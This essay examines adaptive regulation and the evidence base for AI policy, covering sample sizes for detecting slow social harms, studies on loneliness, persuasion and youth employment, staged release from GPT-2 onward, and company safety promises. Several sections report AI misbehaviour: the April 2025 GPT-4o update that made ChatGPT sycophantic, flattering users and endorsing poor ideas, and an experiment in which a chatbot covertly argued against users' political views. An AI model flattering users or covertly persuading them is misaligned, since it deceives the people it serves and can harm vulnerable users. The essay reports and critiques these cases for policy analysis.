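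Presidential orders have not overcome this reluctance. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to re-examine old rules, with little visible effect. Wiener and Ribeiro (2016), in *Environmental Regulation Going Retro*, report that the Obama administration did better, with reviews of several hundred rules, but that very few of its new rules required a future review. Agencies had good reason to check their rules. Wiener and Ribeiro also report that, in several studies, fewer than half of agencies' advance estimates of a rule's effects came within 25% of what happened.

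Even genuine programmes of scheduled revision can weaken. American scientists used to revise nutrition standards about every five years. Since the programme lost its core funding in 1995, they have done so only when someone assembles a group of sponsors for a particular nutrient.

Ecology has a longer and worse record. Since the 1970s ecologists have promoted "adaptive management", in which the people who run a fishery, river or forest treat their policies as experiments. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (1997), the fisheries scientist Carl Walters recalled 25 planning exercises he had taken part in. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had a sound statistical design. Ten years later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters considered more than 100 cases and judged most of them failures because nobody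 carried out the planned experiment. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the work.

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer found a similar pattern in *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013). Of 1,336 articles on adaptive management, 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data.

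These counts show how rarely people complete the loop, but they provide little evidence on whether completing it leads to better policy, because McCray and colleagues classified programmes by their design rather than by the lives they saved. Their best evidence of benefit is indirect. The limits on airborne particles, which the EPA had revised three times by 2010, appeared to account for a large share of the measured benefits of all American regulation. Without those revisions, the limits might still have produced much of this benefit, though probably not all of it, because the early standard targeted visible smoke.

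### Applying the method to AI

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which George Washington University published in September, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, including AI. It argues that regulators should expect to update their rules because they start with little information and the technology keeps changing. For extreme risks, it separately recommends that regulators specify the risks and use scenarios to imagine them before they occur. It also warns that companies may evade rules or provoke a backlash against them, so regulators should help society cope with harm as well as try to prevent it.

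McCray and colleagues were more cautious, and suggested reserving planned adaptation for cases with major factual uncertainties or very large costs and benefits. Many uses of AI meet both conditions, so the two positions differ less over AI than over regulation in general. Planned adaptation's record is a stronger reason to be cautious about making it the default. An agency that must run thirty reviews with money for five will probably run them all poorly, but a legislature that chose five important questions and funded the research could expect to learn something.

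AI governance also lacks an agreed definition of success. The Dutch planners had one, since nearly everyone in the Netherlands wants to avoid floods, but people disagree about whether a teenager who has fewer friends and feels less lonely is better off. Robust decision making can partly help. Analysts can score each policy by several measures, as Lempert and colleagues did, and look for one that people with different values could all accept, though sometimes no such policy will exist.

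Paz wants governments to simulate AI policies before adopting them. He bases this proposal on a system he developed to study why engineering students drop out of university. It combines records of students' progress with a simulation of how they respond to curriculum changes. He found, for example, that a temporary disruption such as a teachers' strike could lead students to drop out permanently when the curriculum was too rigid for them to catch up. He argues that AI companies adapt to rules much as students do, so regulators could test a rule against the companies' likely reactions.

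The comparison is weaker than Paz suggests. Universities record who enrols, passes and leaves every term, so researchers can check a simulation against what students did. Paz acknowledges that data on AI governance are too fragmented, and the rules too new, for comparable analysis. Nobody keeps term-by-term records of friendships, so a simulation of AI companions would rest largely on its designers' assumptions about how people make and lose friends, which researchers disagree about.

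A simple model can still help officials decide what to monitor. Consider a one-hour daily limit on an AI companion. Suppose that teenagers who accept the limit gain three hours a week with friends, while those who move to a more absorbing rival app lose one. If s is the share who move, the average gain is

3(1 − s) − s = 3 − 4s

so the limit does good only if s is below 75%. Nobody knows s in advance, and a simulation that assumed a value for it would prove nothing. But officials who have done the sum know that they should count the teenagers who switch, and that they should reconsider the limit well before the share reaches 75%. The figures of three hours and one hour are guesses too, so the survey would have to check them as well.

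## How slow social effects can be detected

A survey can miss a large harm. Suppose an AI companion makes its users lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. Nobody would notice so small a change in a friend. But if loneliness follows a bell curve and the loneliest 5% of people count as severely lonely, the change raises their share to about 5.5%. Among 100 million users, about half a million additional people would be severely lonely.

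Such an effect may also take years to build up, so a short study may miss it. Other causes can hide it. People might be seeing less of their friends because of phones, rents or working from home, and a national survey would record only the combined effect. Once nearly everyone uses a technology, researchers have few non-users to compare with users.

### How many people a study needs

The most direct way to learn whether a product affects people is to give it to one group, withhold it from another and compare the averages. Chance alone will make the averages differ a little. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect where there is none, and want an 80% chance, called "power", of finding an effect that exists. If the effect is x standard deviations, each group needs

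n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / x² ≈ 15.7 / x²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 | about 120 |
| 0.20 | about 390 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 |

A study with 1,000 people in each group has about a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A finding of "no significant effect" therefore means little unless the researchers also report the smallest effect the study could reliably detect.

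Measuring the same people before and after lets a study use a much smaller sample. If their two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the study needs only 36% as many people, or about 2,300 in each group for an effect of 0.05. Dropout increases the number of people researchers have to recruit. The survey of Character.AI users reached 37% of them a year later, and at that rate researchers would have to recruit 17,000 people to finish with 6,300. The loneliest people may also be the hardest to reach again, and a larger sample does not fix that.

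### Losing the comparison group

These figures assume two groups of equal size. If 95% of people use AI companions, a study that samples people at random needs about 66,000 participants to detect an effect of 0.05, compared with 12,600 if users and non-users are equally common. Researchers can recruit extra non-users, but the remaining 5% probably differ from everyone else in age, income or attitude to technology, and any of these could explain a difference in loneliness.

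Non-users may also feel the effect. If a girl's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, she will see less of them even if she has never used one. Suppose users lose two hours a week with friends and non-users lose one. Comparing the two groups would show a loss of only one hour, which is half of what users lost, and would miss the non-users' loss entirely. Comparing whole schools or towns would avoid much of this problem, but the study would have to include many of them.

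Facebook's early history shows how comparison groups can help detect slow social effects. From 2004, the site opened to one American college after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it, and found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This comparison was possible only because the colleges had joined at different times and a national survey of students' health was already running. Even so, the study was published 18 years after the launch. ChatGPT opened to much of the world on a single day, so researchers cannot make the same comparison for it.

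### What each instrument can see

| Instrument | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Sudden harms that someone blames on AI | Gradual harms, or how common any harm is |
| Company usage data | What millions of people do with a product, as it happens | Life away from the screen, and non-users |
| Randomised trial | Whether a product causes a change | Effects that take years or spread beyond the participants |
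| Panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly | Slow changes in people's lives | What caused them, in most cases |
| Natural experiment, in which an accident of timing or law creates the comparison | Causes, sometimes across whole schools or countries | Anything for which no such accident has occurred |

Incident databases can record events, such as a suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot, but they miss gradual changes, such as a fading friendship. Their totals are also hard to interpret. If reports double from 200 to 400 while users increase from 500 million to 1.25 billion, reports per user fall by a fifth, and a change in journalists' interest could produce either trend. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, draws on OECD work to argue that media reports of incidents are an incomplete measure of harm but can serve as an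 early warning. Several similar reports about one product would be a good reason to start a study.

Companies have far more statistical power than anyone else. A company with ten million users could give half of them a new feature and detect a difference of less than 0.002 standard deviations in anything its servers record. But outsiders can rarely examine these records.

Natural experiments are often too short to detect slow social effects. Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in 2023, and the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block rose. The block lasted long enough to observe that adjustment, but changes in friendship would take far longer to detect.

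### Loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI (2025) reported a trial of how chatbots affect loneliness. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in how the chatbot communicated (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and what people discussed with it (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less with other people.

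Every group had a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the season had caused both changes. A second paper on the project, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the questions they registered beforehand. Those questions compare one way of using a chatbot with another, and none is about whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

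In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to spend, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which would not account for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then became lonelier and talked to the chatbot more. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

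*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long study in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. Without that group, the whole decline would have looked like an effect of the chatbot. On most days, though, the chatbot users were less lonely after their session than the control group was.

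Both results could be true, since a chatbot might comfort someone tonight and leave her with fewer friends in a year. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey, found that heavier users of companion chatbots had smaller social networks, but could not show whether the bots had displaced friends or filled an existing gap. A panel survey could at least show whether the heavy use or the small network came first. To separate the explanations properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people different amounts of chatbot use, including none, and count their hours with friends for several years. Few heavy users would agree to give up their companions for that long. It would be more practical to recruit applicants who had never used a companion, give free subscriptions to a random selection of them, and follow them all.

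### Political persuasion

Findings on persuasion seem to conflict even more sharply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems changed more minds than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when those experts had researched the issue and could win £1,000 bonuses. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of such conversations remained a month later. Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuading people on this scale outside studies.

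*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

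The earlier experiments measured how persuasive an AI system is when someone has agreed to hear its case, while this one measured how much people are persuaded when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

The result is good evidence that covert persuasion was much weaker than open persuasion, but little evidence that it is harmless. By the formula above, reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 takes about 13,600 people in each group, more than four times the total number of participants. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects above about 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier views would help, but probably not enough to distinguish 0.034 from zero. A real shift of one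 point among all of a chatbot's users could also decide a close referendum. Researchers cannot tell from eight weeks of data whether the effect would grow over eight years or wear off. To find out, they would need records of how often people discuss politics with chatbots and repeated surveys of the same people's opinions.

### Jobs for young workers

Employment data are much better than data on friendship, because employers already keep monthly records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It sorted occupations into fifths by "exposure", or how far language models could take over or speed up the work. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment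 in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people but not dismissing more of them.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) also found, in the Banque de France post *Generative AI*, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 contracts a year. But firms that used AI heavily did not employ clearly fewer people overall. According to a November 2026 Head Topics report, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

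The French findings are consistent with one another because hiring can fall sharply while headcount barely changes. A firm of 1,000 people might normally hire 100 a year and lose 100. If it hires only 80, and only 85 leave because other firms are also hiring less, it ends the year with 995. Hiring has fallen by 20% and headcount by 0.5%. Bergeaud and colleagues did find that fewer contracts were ending. A study of total employment could therefore miss a drop in hiring that matters a great deal to a 22-year-old looking for work.

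The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with the American one, because a fall in youth hiring across all kinds of jobs suggests a cause other than AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists proposed interest rates to explain the American gap. Researchers can test the predictions that follow from each explanation.

| If the cause is | the data should show that |
|---|---|
| AI doing beginners' work | firms that adopt AI cut junior hiring more than similar firms that do not |
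| High interest rates | the gap shrinks among jobs less sensitive to interest rates |
| A poor market for graduates | the gap disappears among jobs that need no degree |
| Remote work | the gap disappears among jobs that people cannot do from home |
| A general hiring slump | youth hiring falls equally in exposed and unexposed jobs |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that need no degree and among jobs that people cannot do from home. Adjusting for interest rates barely changed their estimate, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Using Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do, they also found that the decline among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them, and did not follow the same pattern where people mostly used it as a helper.

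Other results weaken the case. Exposed occupations were already following a different path during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records. When the researchers adjusted for interest rates, education and remote work, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18% to about 5%. The margin of error on the adjusted figure runs from a 20% loss to a 10% gain, so AI could have had no effect or could explain the whole original gap. The margin is wide despite data on millions of workers because the comparison is between only 624 occupations.

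It is also unclear whether researchers should adjust for education at all. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require degrees, so if AI replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. The adjustment is correct if graduates are struggling for some other reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call their findings descriptive, not causal. AI probably accounts for some of the American gap, but how much is not yet known.

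The first test in the table would help most, but firms do not adopt AI at random. In a survey that the Banque de France (2026) analysed, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively expected faster growth in employment. AI may have made them grow, or growing firms may have more money to spend on it. A better comparison would follow firms that got access to the same AI tool at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, such as a supplier's waiting list.

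### The evidence dilemma

Officials often have to decide before anyone has run such a comparison. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, but acting on weak evidence may entrench a useless or harmful policy, because rules can become hard to change, like the technologies Collingridge worried about.

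The dilemma is worst for slow social effects. Bengio and colleagues report that there is little long-term research on sustained chatbot use, and that researchers have limited access to records of real conversations and lack methods for detecting effects that accumulate across a society. Companies also have less reason to prevent a harm when it is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to them.

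Legislatures have serious reasons to demand evidence before acting. A legislature that had read only the week-long study of AI companions might have subsidised them, or banned them if it had read only about the lonely heavy users, without good grounds for either. When nobody has established a harm, the drawbacks of a restriction are also more certain than its benefits. And a rule that covers everyone from the first day leaves no comparison group, as a universal release does, so nobody may ever discover that the rule was a mistake.

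The problem with any policy of waiting for proof is that nobody has to produce the evidence. A company has little reason to pay for a five-year study that might hurt its sales, and outsiders lack its data. Leaded petrol shows the danger of relying on companies for evidence, since the additive's makers funded the leading research on its safety.

### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that wants to base its policy on evidence should start with rules that help people identify and study risks. These first rules should make companies and governments gather the missing evidence. They can be justified long before a ban can, because they cost less and are useful even if the product turns out to be harmless.

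Current proposals mostly concern reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from the leading developers. Xavier proposes that public bodies review their AI arrangements on a fixed cycle, perhaps every three or six months, and examine incidents and near misses each time. Several jurisdictions have set up incident reporting, though Bengio and colleagues consider it too new for anyone to know how useful it will be.

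Reports alone would not reveal how companions affect friendship, because they provide no comparison. Delaying a rule for some people can create one. The company with the one-hour limit did this by starting the limit a year later for some teenagers. A government could introduce a national limit first in half its regions, chosen by lottery, and survey the same teenagers in both halves before and after the first half adopts it. Regulators could also require a company to withhold a major new feature from a random 1% of its users for two years, and to let independent researchers survey both groups.

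People may object that it is unfair to treat citizens differently by lottery. The objection is weaker when nobody knows which half will be better off, and governments already often introduce programmes region by region. Privacy is a harder problem, since matching survey answers to conversations would give researchers very intimate records. Totals, such as minutes of use per day, would often be enough. Small firms could not afford a study of 12,000 people, so the duty would have to fall on the largest companies or the state would have to pay.

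A lottery would also measure the limit's effects only during the first year. Once the limit covered every region, the two groups of teenagers would differ only in when it had begun, so researchers studying the effects of a decade of use would have little left to compare.

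## Releasing AI systems in stages

AI companies seldom wait for experiments like these. They learn about a product's effects mostly by releasing it, watching how people use it and adjusting the next version. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and treats it as part of its approach to safety.

### GPT-2

The practice of releasing AI systems in stages began with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but published only a version with 124 million weights. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. OpenAI called this decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, publishing larger versions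 one at a time and studying each before the next. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights came out in May and August, and the full model in November.

Outside researchers studied the model in the meantime. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make it write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. When Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text, the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

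OpenAI also said the small rise in the score, from 6.72 to 6.91, made it more inclined to release the full model. That reasoning becomes dangerous if a company keeps repeating it, because twenty releases that each added 0.1 would raise the score by 2 points, yet none would look like a reason to stop. A ceiling chosen before the first release would prevent this, but OpenAI never set one. In August it said only that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plan.

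### What the method assumes

OpenAI argues that iterative deployment reveals faults that tests miss, gives society time to adjust, and provides lessons that carry over to the next system.

The best early evidence about hidden faults comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 through an online service it could monitor. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. It limited the length of the model's answers because people had written long texts in past propaganda campaigns. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. Staff caught hundreds of people misusing the model, some in ways nobody had expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies.

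Staged release works only if someone can see a fault and trace it to the system, and if the damage done in the meantime is tolerable. Spam meets these conditions because it appears in the model's output, but social effects often don't. OpenAI's internal studies of social effects "often raised more questions than answers", and the company did not have a good understanding of the model's net effect on jobs.

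The claim that staged release gives people time to adjust assumes that they will use the time. In 2019 OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2, and warned that it was too unreliable to use alone. If 50 of 1,000 student essays were machine-written and such a detector wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag about 48 machine-written essays and about 48 by honest students. The warning came three years before ChatGPT, yet teachers still turned to detectors. Liang and colleagues found that such detectors often mistook non-native English speakers' writing for machine-written text.

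Whether lessons from one release apply to the next depends on how closely the two systems resemble each other. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all mental tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But the document calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

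Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and he doubts that OpenAI's releases do this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that several past models already felt like leaps. He worries most about future leaps, when existing safeguards might fail just as failure became more dangerous. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, as long as companies use it partly to find out when to stop.

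The company also has to remember what it learned. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers noticed that users of Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology, were becoming dependent on their AI companions. One of the researchers, Gretchen Krueger, tested how the technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and some of the answers alarmed her. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together. Five years later, OpenAI's pre-release checks still did not include a test for emotional reliance. Krueger has said that some harm to users was foreseen.

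### Was the caution over GPT-2 a mistake?

OpenAI's 2025 statement cites GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution", which it attributes to the old expectation of a sudden leap. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment (Altman, 2026).

Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputes this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release was incremental, that OpenAI shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts thanked it for its caution. He says none of the caution was based on expecting a leap. He fears that the new account sets up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models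 unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The 2019 announcements support Brundage's account of the motive, though he co-wrote one of them. They discuss fake news, spam, impersonation and how soon others could copy the model, but do not mention a leap to AGI. His description of the release as gradual fits the full nine months better than February, when OpenAI had promised only further discussion.

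Altman is right that no great harm followed the release of GPT-2, but that does not make the worry unreasonable, since nobody could have known it in February 2019. Waiting a few months preserved the option of withholding the model, which OpenAI would have lost by publishing it. Altman's own principles call for caution under uncertainty and looser limits as evidence arrives, and OpenAI followed that approach with GPT-2.

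A stronger criticism is that the delay achieved little. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. Still, two other teams adopted staged release for their own models, and in August nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2.

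### The flattering update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a better test of the method, because ChatGPT by then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users by flattering them or endorsing whatever they thought. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like those that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the score that had kept sycophancy in check.

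The update passed its formal checks. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and the tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of the checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged it, as former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), and its rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

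The only warning came from staff who tested the model by hand. OpenAI says some of them felt the behaviour was slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, managers trusted the user figures over the testers. Those figures could not have revealed the problem, because flattery made people like the product more, and a more flattering version might have scored even higher.

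OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. Users complained at once. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday, four days after the release began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

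OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The withdrawal was an ad hoc revision, but OpenAI applied part of what it learned to later releases.

### What the withdrawal did not fix

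The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it to avoid losing improvements in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman had received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

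The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of the cases occurred outside the few days of the April update. A list of cases cannot show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first published estimates of how common such conversations were. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates depend on what people type, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused these signs.

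Rare harms are hard to detect before a full release. Suppose an update raised the share of users showing signs of apparent psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. In an A/B test with 100,000 people on each version, about 70 would show signs on the old version and 84 on the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reliable test would need more than 600,000 people on each version. After a full release, the difference would be obvious if someone were tracking the rate.

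OpenAI made its models safer. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But by then many people had grown attached to GPT-4o, and their protests had already made OpenAI bring it back once.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the consequences of that attachment by early 2026. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain. A California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm. Yet one user said the model had talked him out of killing himself, and called its removal "evil". In public, OpenAI (2026) gave different reasons for retiring the model. It said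 that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of those users tried to build their own.

| Problem | How it came to light | Time until OpenAI dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the April update | Users posted examples | 4 days |
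| Sycophancy in the restored version | Emails to Altman, then reports of crises | More than 4 months, until GPT-5 became the default |
| Attachment to GPT-4o | Protests when OpenAI removed it | 21 months from release to retirement |

Iterative deployment worked well for flattery, which anyone could see in a single conversation and which OpenAI could reverse by restoring older software. It worked much more slowly for dependence, which harmed a small minority of users, and by the time OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o, the removal itself caused distress. In the terms of the earlier trial example, the detection probability was high for flattery and low for dependence. An effect on friendship that took ten years to develop would be even harder to detect.

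### Releases that nobody can recall

OpenAI could make all these corrections only because it ran the model itself. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the copies, and it loses most of the evidence of how people use them. Mowshowitz argues that a company can therefore release a model much more aggressively when it keeps the weights. Even GPT-2's staged release had these limits, since OpenAI could not reverse any stage and could use what it learned only to decide on the next one. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI accepts that anyone publishing the weights of a highly capable model should first consider how a malicious person might modify it.

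A leak can also cut a staged release short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, but substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

Keeping a model's weights private also has drawbacks. The company decides who may examine the model, and outside testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of testers and protect those who criticize the model, while keeping the release reversible.

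### Who sets the pace

Critics object that competition decides when companies release models, whatever their principles. OpenAI's conduct in October 2025 is good evidence for this. GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but some users found it cold. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he said the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and his goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

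OpenAI has given two partial replies. In 2022 it argued that safety and usefulness often go together, since customers greatly preferred models trained to follow their instructions. It acknowledged that this would not always be true, and the flattering update was a clear exception. In 2026 Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. The second reply is better because a company that slows down alone may lose its users to a less careful rival. But Altman does not say what would trigger such a period or who would declare one.

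Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objects that gradual release can expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. He also calls it reckless experimentation on the public, which raises a separate question of consent. Nolan notes that OpenAI's 2025 statement did not mention releasing a model in stages, for example by giving it to a small internal group first.

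By 2026 OpenAI was releasing at least some of its strongest systems in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed faults that tests had missed, and that the company then paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and restored limited access. The company's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, listed in its *Research and releases*, covers critical cybersecurity capabilities, stronger safeguards against misuse and expanded monitoring.

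Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept expanding its consumer products. In October 2026 it began adding a system of autonomous agents to ChatGPT. Two weeks later, eight state attorneys general sued the company, and many of their accusations echoed earlier ones against the social media company Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

Releasing a powerful model first to a company's own staff is a sensible way to find technical faults. But an internal release gives the public no time to adjust to the model, and engineers who use it for work are unlikely to discover how it affects a lonely fifteen-year-old.

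## Company safety policies and revisable promises

OpenAI never said in advance what result would make it stop releasing larger versions of GPT-2. Its rival Anthropic tried to settle such questions beforehand in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023. The policy listed the safeguards Anthropic would need before training or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities, and committed the company to pause if those safeguards were not ready. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy eight times, and one revision had removed the commitment to pause.

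People can rely on a company's promise only if the promise is hard for the company to change, but the company has to be able to change its policy to learn from experience.

### Why a sincere promise may fail

Economists call a plan "time-inconsistent" if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in 1977. A government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will never pay for flood defences there. Once the houses exist, however, protecting them is the better choice, and people who expect this will build there.

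An AI company can sincerely promise to pause and still not be believed. Suppose that in the first year it considers promising to pause if its next model could help someone make a biological weapon and its safeguards are not ready. If people believe the promise, the company gains 10 units of benefit, because careful researchers will want to work there and regulators will trust it. In the second year, the model meets those conditions, and pausing would lose the company 6 units. Making and keeping the promise would still leave it 4 units ahead, so it is sincere when it makes the promise. But by the second year it already has the 10 units. If breaking the promise would lose it only 2 units through embarrassment, it will break the promise. Anyone who can work this out in the first year will not believe the promise, so the company will never gain the 10 units.

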